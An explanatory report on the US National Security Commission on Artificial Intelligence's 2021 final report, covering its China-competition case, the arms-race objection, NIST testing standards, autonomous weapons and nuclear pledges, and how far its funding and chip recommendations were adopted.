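# The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: its 2021 final report and what came of it

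## The commission and its case that the United States was unprepared

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 as a temporary body to advise Congress and the president on what AI meant for national security and what the government should do about it. Its 15 members issued a 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, and the commission closed on 1 October 2021. Its advice took effect only where Congress wrote it into law or the executive branch acted on it.

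Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018, created the commission. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, named Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. Congress told the commission to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of ..." for the country's security and defence needs, wording that the Federal Register (2021) later repeated. Lawmakers had thus already decided that development should advance, and wanted to know how. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) noted that the members also had to consider the risks of military AI, its implications for international law and the ethics of its future uses.

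The NDAA, the yearly law in which Congress sets defence policy, became the main route by which the commission's proposals passed into law. Congress has enacted one every year for more than sixty years, so lawmakers often use it to pass other policies. The NDAA authorises a programme and names a sum for it, but a separate appropriations act has to supply the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), an authorisation has historically been a fairly reliable sign of how Congress views the appropriation to come. The commission's own budget also needed an appropriation, after the 2018 law authorised $10 million for it (Edwards, 2018, *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*).

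Members of the administration and the chairs of congressional committees chose the commissioners. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report describes them as technologists, business executives, academic leaders and national security professionals. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. The technologists included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The heads of Oracle and of Amazon's cloud business were also members, and the commissioners' business interests later drew criticism.

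The commissioners started work in the spring of 2019 and published advice as they went, because they thought the technology was moving too fast to wait for a final report. Their first report came out in July 2019. Two interim reports followed, in November 2019 and October 2020, along with two quarterly memorandums and a set of papers on COVID-19. In July 2020, at the first meeting the commission streamed live, the members unanimously approved 35 recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The October 2020 report had 66 more. Congress put a number of these recommendations into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 before the members met on 1 March 2021 and unanimously approved the final report, as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) recorded. They spent their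 remaining seven months pressing for action on it.

### The argument from competition

Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They based this conclusion on three claims about the world and a judgement about timing.

The commissioners held that AI will be a major source of national power because a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an edge in any field, civilian or military. The military argument in NSCAI's *Final Report* is about speed. Human operators cannot keep up with drone swarms, missile attacks or automated cyberattacks without AI of their own, so a country that does not adopt it is less able to defend itself. The commission's evidence was mostly demonstrations. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*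 (2020) lists a US military test in which an AI-powered command system shot down a cruise missile, a simulated dogfight in which AI beat an experienced pilot, and a text generator whose paragraphs read as if a person had written them. It also mentions AI-generated online personas that adversaries had already used for disinformation.

The commission also made a stronger claim, that advances in AI build on themselves and give large advantages to whoever moves first. The executive summary presents this as something "we know" but offers no evidence. The claim matters because if followers can catch up cheaply, a year in second place does little harm. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", which suggests that followers can. They partly answered this by saying that the need for computing power and data was soaring at the cutting edge, and that only a few big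 companies and powerful states might be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

The commission also claimed that China could overtake the United States. In the ninth chapter, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners wrote that the leading indexes of AI progress generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. They pointed to Chinese firms' advances in language processing and face recognition, the volume of respected Chinese research, heavy investment in startups, and state plans that guided ministries, universities and companies. Most of this evidence measures activity and intent. The indexes come closest to a direct comparison, and they favoured the United States. The commissioners wrote that Chinese progress troubled them as a security matter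 only because a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests runs the country. Schmidt and Work also pointed to a physical weakness, because a single plant, across 110 miles of water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips.

The commission contrasted this rival with a US government that talked about AI leadership but did little to secure it. Several White House offices each handled part of technology policy, and only the president could reconcile their work. Federal spending on research and development was 0.7 per cent of GDP in 2018, down from a peak that the commission put at above 2 per cent in the 1970s. The government had tightened visas for skilled workers while talking about a global contest for talent, and the security agencies lacked people who could buy, build and use AI. The evidence on organisation and staffing is more relevant than the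 spending figure, which covers research of every kind and so shows a general decline but little about AI in particular.

Schmidt and Work borrowed a dilemma from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state: leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and by the time they know enough, that freedom has often gone. They therefore called for immediate action to make the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025. For the Defense Department, this meant laying foundations such as shared digital infrastructure, a digitally literate workforce, and faster buying and budgeting. It also meant new concepts of how to fight, performance goals, and a design for a network that joins the services. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* extends the goal to individual soldiers, who were to have basic digital literacy and access to the necessary infrastructure and software. Kissinger's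 dilemma is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it does not settle which action to take, and putting a weapon into service too early can also close off choices.

The final report has 16 chapters in two parts. Part I covers defence against AI-enabled threats and the government's own use of AI, from warfare and intelligence to testing and civil liberties. Part II covers the economic and technological contest, including talent, research, chips and alliances. Separate "Blueprints for Action" turn the chapters into steps for named agencies, with draft bills and executive orders. The commissioners wrote that their recommendations interlock and "must be taken together". Eleven days later, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that the recommendations "work best" when taken together. This claim is softer, and more realistic because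 legislators choose provisions one at a time.

In the ninth chapter, the commission rejects competing through a state-directed economy or a general break with Chinese science and commerce. It recommends "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors and a regular high-level dialogue with China to look for joint work on problems such as climate change and disaster relief.

### The arms-race objection

Inside Defense, a trade publication, observed that the commission approached most of its findings "through the lens of competition with China". The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* said the report echoed the Cold War. It warned that military technology would take money that could go to medical research or climate work, and that universities would force out scholars with even slight connections to China. The warning about scholars is overstated,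 because although the commission wanted stronger visa vetting to limit problematic research collaborations, it also wanted more skilled immigrants and called academic ties with China "often mutually beneficial".

The commission had received a more careful form of the objection five months before it finished. On 30 September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with the safe use of technology) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, answered its call for public comment. Their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) accepted that the United States should respond to Chinese investment with its own and try to keep its commercial and military edge, but denied that great-power competition could be the sole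 focus of policy.

The three organisations reasoned that an AI race can make the country that runs it less safe in several ways. Outsiders find it harder to judge a rival's AI than to count its tanks, so each side may assume the worst and arm accordingly. AI could weaken a nuclear power's confidence that it could retaliate after a surprise attack, and deterrence depends on that confidence. Automated systems that react to one another in fractions of a second could start an unintended "flash war". Haste also leads countries to deploy systems before they are ready, and those systems fail. As evidence of the danger of speed, the organisations cited a 2020 wargame at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, in which the pace of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. A wargame can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is with real commanders.

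The submission also argued that a strategy that assumes permanent hostility with China may remain in place after the hostility ends, since most analysts failed to predict the Soviet collapse and the thaw that came with it. It therefore asked for institutions that could adapt if relations eased, and warned that strict barriers around American technology could damage both competitiveness and liberty.

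The commission adopted much of this diagnosis. The fourth chapter of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and favour designs that leave people little time to intervene. It also warned that AI-enabled systems could cause unintended escalation if they failed, interacted in untested combinations or misread a signal. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* identified battlefield decision-making as the only area where the report expressed concern about rapid weaponisation.

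The final report came closest to what the three organisations had requested on diplomacy. They wanted talks on AI safety with competitors as well as allies, new procedures for calming a crisis, and human oversight of any AI that controls nuclear weapons. The commission recommended that the United States discuss AI in its existing security dialogue with Russia and create an equivalent with China. It also wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "tripwires" in the systems themselves to stop automatic escalation. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) for the ninth chapter kept the security talks with China separate from the science dialogue, to protect them from disputes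 elsewhere in the relationship. The fourth chapter relies on regular talks and does not include the submission's request for more emergency lines between senior officials.

The commission rejected the three organisations' main request on autonomous weapons, which was for a new executive order on proliferation, nuclear instability and escalation. The order would also have required the State Department to assess possible international rules, including a ban. The commissioners thought the order unnecessary because they judged existing Pentagon procedures capable of keeping such weapons safe and lawful. They also opposed a global ban.

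Several other requests got half an answer:

- The submission called for senior AI posts on the National Security Council. The commission proposed a separate technology council under the vice president.
- The submission asked for more applied AI research on pandemics and climate change. The commission made biosecurity a top-tier priority and named climate change as a subject for work with China, but the executive summary sets out no research programme for either.
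- Technical advice for countries that receive American aid does appear in the fifteenth chapter, where NSCAI ties it to a plan for offering alternatives to Chinese-made digital infrastructure.
- The commission backed research on robust and reliable AI and better testing at the Defense Department, which goes some way towards the requests on safety.
- The submission wanted government forecasters to pay particular attention to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The executive summary does not mention it.

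This overlap does not prove that the submission changed anyone's mind. For example, the commissioners cited a January 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for the incidents agreement.

The two sides still disagreed about where the danger lay. The three organisations worried that political and military incentives inside the Pentagon could favour speed over safety, while the commissioners worried mainly about other countries' weapons. The commissioners trusted American procedures, found little evidence that Russia or China had equivalents, and concluded that American restraint would not be reciprocated. This is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about incentives. The pressure to field untested systems that the commissioners described would act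 on every state in a race, and they gave no reason why the United States would be exempt.

The commission reasoned differently about nuclear launch. It argued that if each country were confident that the others kept humans in charge, each would have less incentive to automate, so even an unverifiable pledge could help. It called this a prisoner's dilemma, but in a strict prisoner's dilemma reassurance changes nothing, because each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. The commission was describing an assurance problem, in which fear drives the race and credible promises can slow it. The arms-race objection depends on whether the wider contest in military AI has the same structure, which the fourth chapter does not address.

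The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) repeats the concern almost point for point: weaker confidence in a second strike, false alarms in early-warning systems, and pressure on human judgement from the speed of operations.

### China and the language of a race since 2021

The commission gave China about a decade to overtake the United States in AI, so its forecast cannot be tested until around 2031. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits a close contest in which the United States still leads. A report from JPMorganChase's research centre describes the two countries as "increasingly operating as peer competitors", which is close to Schmidt and Work's 2021 phrase, "an AI peer in many areas". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of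 the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and has assessed the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart. This suggests that the US government does not consider the models harmless. The paper also describes American export controls on advanced chips as an effort to "maintain and grow" an advantage over China, which implies that the United States still has one.

The commission was right to treat China as a near-equal, but nothing here shows that China has overtaken the United States. The forecast will be hard to judge even in 2031, because the commission said China would pull ahead "if current trends do not change", and the United States has since restricted China's access to advanced chips. If the United States is still ahead in 2031, supporters can credit the restrictions and sceptics can say that the threat was never so great.

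The language of a race has since become blunter. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by the Wilson Center, says that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and presents itself as the roadmap for winning. The Wilson Center reads the plan as assuming that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits for decades. The commission made a similar claim about first movers. JPMorganChase is more cautious and writes only that leadership has the "potential" to bring such advantages.

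Along with their call to win, the commissioners had recommended two standing dialogues with Beijing. The Wilson Center's review of the plan's diplomatic work mentions no talks with China. It covers export packages, their financing and Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. In June 2026, 35 countries signed the initiative's AI statement.

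## Safety: testing by NIST and limits on autonomous weapons

The commissioners thought the United States could make military AI safe enough through better testing, human judgment and clear accountability, and they opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. Chapter 7 of the final report sets out the general method, and Chapter 4 deals with weapons.

### Justified confidence

*Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the seventh chapter of NSCAI's report, takes the term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. It means trust based on evidence about how a system performs. Under the standard, people need this evidence before they depend on a system, and it must be stronger the more they depend on it. The commission accepted that good performance often comes with some risk, so it left officials to judge in each case how much confidence was enough.

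The commission's argument for the standard was mostly practical. If AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them. That is a good reason to fix a system that fails often. It offers less protection against a weapon whose failures are rare but disastrous, because commanders might well adopt it anyway.

The chapter makes recommendations in five areas:

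- AI systems are brittle at the edge of their competence, and engineers struggle to predict where that edge lies. The commission wanted more research on security, robustness and ways to explain a system's behaviour, along with designs that catch errors and limit the damage when a component fails.
- People trust machines too much in some situations and too little in others. The commission asked national security laboratories to study how people and AI work together, including when control should pass between them.
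- Existing tests could not show that an AI system would perform as intended. The commission wanted the Defense Department to test continuously, update its test ranges and make testing tools easier to get.
- Only the Defense Department had a dedicated official for responsible AI. The commission wanted a full-time senior official in every agency critical to national security and in each armed service.
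- Agencies found it hard to see how their systems behaved in use. The commission called for monitoring, audits, a review of the riskiest systems, and a way for people to appeal when an AI system affects them.

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) check that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. The commissioners wrote that AI would need "an entirely new type of TEVV". Agencies had no common measures of trustworthiness, and scientists knew less about why, when and how AI systems fail than about other systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, explained the technical problem in an April 2026 paper. Older weapons such as the Patriot air-defence system follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from data. A model that learned from overhead images of Houston would do badly on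 images of Russia or Germany, and might give no sign that it was wrong. Passing a test in one setting is therefore little evidence that a system will work in another, and the commission suggested that agencies retest a system whenever they move it to a new setting.

Much of this thinking came from a group under Eric Horvitz, the commissioner from Microsoft. He chaired the commission's work on ethics and responsible AI, alongside commissioners Jason Matheny, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021). The commission published an early version of the group's paper, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2020 and included an updated version in an appendix to the final report. Horvitz and colleagues describe its ideas as "instrumental" to the chapters on testing and on civil liberties. They wanted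 to turn the general principles that agencies had already adopted into engineering practice, and they described their recommendations as a minimum.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, still uses the term "justified confidence" and treats it as a core concept in getting users to accept AI. This is weak evidence of the commission's influence, since the term was already in the engineering standard.

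### What NIST did with the task

The commission wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and voluntary technical standards, to "provide and regularly refresh a set of standards, performance metrics, and tools". These were to support "qualified confidence" in AI models, data, training environments and predicted outcomes. NIST would lead the work and consult experts and users in industry, universities and government. The proposal would not have given NIST the power to require anyone to use the results.

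Congress had already given NIST a similar job in section 5301 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which it approved on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report. According to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021), the section required NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to produce a risk management framework within two years. The framework had to include standards for assessing trustworthiness, shared definitions of terms such as "safety" and "explainability", and case studies.

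The law was passed before the final report came out, so the report cannot have caused it. The commission's 2020 advice did feed into the same act and may have helped bring about the NIST provision, but Stanford HAI's summary does not connect that provision with the commission. NIST was also working on the subject before the commission had said much about it. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) cites NIST's 2019 plan for federal work on AI standards.

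NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. In a June 2025 reply to its outside advisers, NIST (2025) described the framework as a tool for considering and managing the benefits and risks of AI, and said it was helping federal agencies apply it. The framework helps organisations decide what to check, but the commission also wanted tools for doing the checks, and those have taken much longer.

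NIST announced a pilot project in March 2025 to speed up AI standards, and chose TEVV as one of its first two topics after feedback from outside experts and companies. Later that year NIST (2025) invited comments on the outline of a "zero draft", a text it would eventually submit to a private standards body as a proposed voluntary standard. Lane, writing for NIST in January 2026, still listed testing methods and metrics among the areas where people had identified an urgent need for standards, and found no shared way to measure whether AI standards achieve their goals. In February 2026 NIST issued guidance on the statistical validity of AI benchmarks, according to Jamison's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). By August, more than five years after the commission's request, NIST was still asking for comments on a four-stage method for designing tests,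 which UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* (2026) describes as adaptable to language models and AI agents.

NIST's best-known AI work, testing the most capable commercial models, has a different origin. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that the Biden administration set up the process to mirror the AI safety institutes of Britain and the European Union. In the seventh chapter of its final report, the commission had asked NIST for standards and tools, but had not proposed that the agency examine companies' models before release. The commission's closest proposal, in the eighth chapter, was for independent centres to test national security systems that could affect people in the United States.

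Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established NIST's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group in which the centre works with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies to test models for national security risks. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. Executive Gov, a trade site, reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

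A month later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the leading role to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST's role is to be consulted, through the commerce secretary. The director of the NSA decides which models the scheme covers, and the order does not name NIST among those the director must consult on that decision.

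Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful part anyway, because it has so much of the government's technical expertise. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reported that the administration finalised the scheme in early August but would not publish it. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House in June after press reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd, who supported the NSA's involvement, asked the administration to let the centre continue its work and publish where possible, because open results help other researchers. A classified process can protect dangerous details, but it does little to provide the common public measures that the commission wanted from NIST.

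The commission requested little money for what it called a priority task. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists $25 million for AI testbeds at NIST, $1.2 million for the independent testing centres and $3.3 million for a standards team of 11 people, five of them from NIST. The total is less than $30 million a year, compared with $8 billion for AI research at the Defense Department. The only line for the seventh chapter, $21.5 million, would have paid for responsible-AI officials in other agencies. NIST could also have received part of a much larger sum for civilian AI research, but the table reserves none of it for testing.

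CAISI's legal position was also weak, because a commerce secretary can reshape the centre, as Lutnick did, until Congress passes a law establishing one. A June 2026 bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish an AI centre at NIST, in the same title of the 2021 act that contains NIST's original mandate.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) traced this definition to Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department policy that has governed such weapons since November 2012. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, a standard that does not require a person to approve each shot.

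In the fourth chapter, NSCAI held that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight, if a human commander or operator authorises their use. It also trusted the Pentagon's procedures, doubted those of rivals and opposed a global ban.

The commission's confidence in existing procedures is hard to reconcile with its call, in the seventh chapter, for an entirely new type of testing. The two positions are compatible only if "procedures" means the rules about who must approve a weapon and what they must ask for. The directive has such rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires hardware and software tests, training for operators and controls that they can readily understand. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But a review board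 cannot establish that a weapon is safe if nobody yet knows how to test it properly. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders have little information for checking the commission's judgment.

Human authorisation is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, describe how American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. People were in the loop both times, but they did not fully understand the automated system and were not effectively in control of it. The commission knew that people over-trust machines and proposed better training and design. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants the law to require at least five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal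 force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. Five seconds is very little time to question a machine's advice, but the rule would stop the military from treating instant approval as human judgment.

The chapter's five recommendations include the talks with Russia and China and the public statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The commission also wanted the United States to agree with allies on standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. The other two were for research into how to verify future arms control agreements and how to stop autonomous weapons spreading, for example with features that lock out unauthorised users.

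The Defense Department revised the directive in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a department news story reprinted by ASDNews, describes the directive's core as unchanged and attributes the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and the security environment. This fits the commission's view that the existing approach was sound, but the story gives no sign that the commission prompted the revision.

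President Trump ordered another revision of the directive in a memorandum on 5 June 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The update was therefore due in early September. A yearly review makes sense because the technology is changing so fast, but the memorandum also directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, how he would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum more favourably because it also requires "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

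The department's plans for these weapons have meanwhile grown. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting up an autonomous warfare command that Hegseth had proposed two months before.

### The nuclear pledge

The commissioners thought that even an unverifiable promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches could reassure rivals. The promise would change little for the United States, since American policy already required the president's explicit authorisation for a launch. The commissioners still wanted AI to help with early warning, where it might catch false alarms.

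They also noted in a footnote that a pledge will not persuade leaders who think machines are more likely than their own officers to carry out a launch order. Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s, illustrates another limit of such a pledge. Depp and Scharre explain that if its sensors detect a nuclear attack and senior commanders do not respond, Perimeter passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer. Soviet leaders wanted to be sure of retaliation even if an American strike killed them. A promise that a human would order the American strike would have done little to reassure them.

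Governments have nonetheless pledged that only humans will authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The commission had asked for this pledge in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy. In the October 2022 review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. This is broader than the commission's wording, which covered only the authorisation. Given the timing and content, the commission may have had some influence, but senior officers had been making the same point since at least 2019, and the review put existing policy into writing.

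The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* covers the later history. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a version of the principle into the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, and the Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026. Russia stated in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

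The statements do not specify what a human in the loop must do. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer may simply hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or whether someone must first examine the data. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. The pledge was meant to give each side confidence in the others, but promises this vague can provide only a little.

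### The dispute over binding limits

The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and that many non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Better testing does not answer the objection that it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, however accurate the machine is.

The commissioners opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons mainly on practical grounds. They expected the weapons to bring military and even humanitarian benefits, and they considered it technically impossible at the time to verify compliance with arms control for AI weapons. They also wanted American officials to warn allies that joining such a treaty could make it harder to fight alongside the United States.

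The commission was willing to accept a nuclear pledge that could not be verified, but not a ban on autonomous weapons that could not be verified. The difference is what the United States would lose if others cheated. It had no plans to automate nuclear launches, so the pledge gave up nothing, whereas a ban would take away weapons that it wanted and that a rival might secretly keep. This is a reasonable argument against an unverifiable total ban, but a weaker one against narrower limits that the United States could set for itself, such as a legal minimum for human involvement.

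The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued for limits in American law. Its *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed the commission's proposals for risk assessments, an independent auditor and stronger privacy oversight, but objected that the commission proposed no substantive limits on the use of AI for Congress to enact and did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. EPIC warned that without binding limits the technology would outpace regulation, and accused the commission of putting the problem off.

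The commission did want Congress to impose some legal duties, including risk and impact assessments by agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). But an agency can complete an assessment and go ahead anyway, so EPIC's description was fair. The commission proposed a task force to recommend legal limits later. Its caution had a rationale, because a law that fixes technical rules too early can become outdated.

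Events in 2026 have strengthened EPIC's argument. The rules on autonomous weapons are still mostly department policy, and the president could order them revised with one memorandum. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic tried to set limits by contract, insisting that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Klare recounts. The dispute was in federal court in September.

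Congress has begun to consider its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved some. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s, when it required an "affirmative human decision" in strategic missile defence. Depp and Scharre point out that a later administration more willing to take risks could not drop such a requirement without going back to Congress.

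## What the commission recommended and what was adopted

The government acted on many of the commission's proposals but rarely gave them the money or authority the commissioners wanted. Chip manufacturing is the main exception. Published tallies of the commission's success vary widely because they count different things.

### Money for AI research

In its funding table, NSCAI asked for $2 billion for AI research outside defence in fiscal year 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026, for a total of $62 billion over five years. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the blueprint for the eleventh chapter, starts the doubling from a baseline of $1 billion in 2020. Doubling every year from that baseline would reach $64 billion by 2026, so the funding schedule is a year behind the one this description implies.

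In their letter, Schmidt and Work gave a different figure, asking for $40 billion as a "modest down payment" without breaking it down. They probably added the $32 billion for 2026 to the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for AI research at the Defense Department, which AIP reported as a target for 2025. If so, annual spending would have reached $40 billion by 2026, and the whole programme would have cost far more.

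Other entries in the funding table are also easy to misread. One describes a ten-year, $1 billion programme for the intelligence agencies, but the column beside it lists $1 billion every year. Another is for a National Technology Foundation, a new agency to turn research into usable technology, with a budget rising to $20 billion a year. The foundation would have spent part of the $32 billion, so adding the two lines counts some money twice. The commission called all its figures initial estimates. In 2022 Congress put a technology directorate inside the existing National Science Foundation (NSF) instead of creating the new foundation.

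Actual spending on civilian AI research barely grew. The government's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) adds up what the agencies spend:

| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Federal AI research outside defence | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion | 78% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
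| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (request) | 7% |

The 2023 figure is from NITRD's earlier tally, and the others are from its *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), minus the share of the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* gives the same $3.3 billion for 2025 and concludes that the country has "fallen far short".

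The 2026 figure is the president's request and probably understates what agencies spent. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding when it finished the 2026 appropriations in January. If AI research funding stayed at its 2025 level, it would still be about a tenth of the commission's target.

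A newer programme, the Genesis Mission, could raise annual federal spending on civilian AI research. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies to use AI in science. It does not split the money by year, and some will go to designing weapons components. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, which means much of it may not be new. Even if agencies spent an extra $5 billion on civilian research in a single year, the total would be about a quarter of the $32 billion the commission recommended.

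Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to CSIS, and the United States has kept its lead with a small fraction of the federal money the commission thought necessary. This weakens the case for that particular sum. But CSIS argues that companies underinvest in early-stage work whose benefits spread to everyone, such as research into how AI systems reach their outputs. The commission had a similar worry about universities, which were losing professors and graduate students to industry. More corporate spending does not solve that problem and may make it worse.

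The Defense Department also fell well short of the $8 billion the commission recommended, with about $850 million of AI research in 2025 by NITRD's figures. But NITRD counts research in computing and networking, and may miss AI work inside weapons programmes. Funding for university-based AI research institutes also fell short. The commission asked for 30 more, at $200 million a year for three years, but agencies spent $118.5 million on all such institutes in 2023, and Congress provided $69 million for 2024.

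### Chips

Schmidt and Work wrote that reviving American chip manufacturing would take "perhaps $35 billion" in federal investment and incentives. The six chip items in the funding table add up to $34 billion. Of this, $15 billion was for grants to build factories, at an average of $3 billion per project. The rest was for a national semiconductor centre, a programme for advanced packaging (the step that joins chips into a working unit), and research at the Defense Department, NSF and the Energy Department.

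Congress went further in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided $52.7 billion. Of that, $39 billion was for manufacturing incentives, more than twice what the commission had proposed for factories. Factories' share of the funding also rose, from about 44 per cent of the commission's $34 billion to about 74 per cent of the money in the act.

The commission can claim only part of the credit. Congress had authorised the factory grants before the final report, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and the later act supplied the money. Lawmakers also had reasons to act that had little to do with AI. A chip shortage was hurting car manufacturers by then, and Schmidt and Work cited an estimate that it had cost one American company $2.5 billion.

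### People and institutions

Schmidt and Work called the lack of skilled people the "single greatest inhibitor" to the government's use of AI. The commission proposed a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would train technologists for the civil service. It also proposed a National Reserve Digital Corps, which VentureBeat described as a way to hire technologists temporarily. The academy would have needed $40 million to start, and the corps would have needed $16 million a year.

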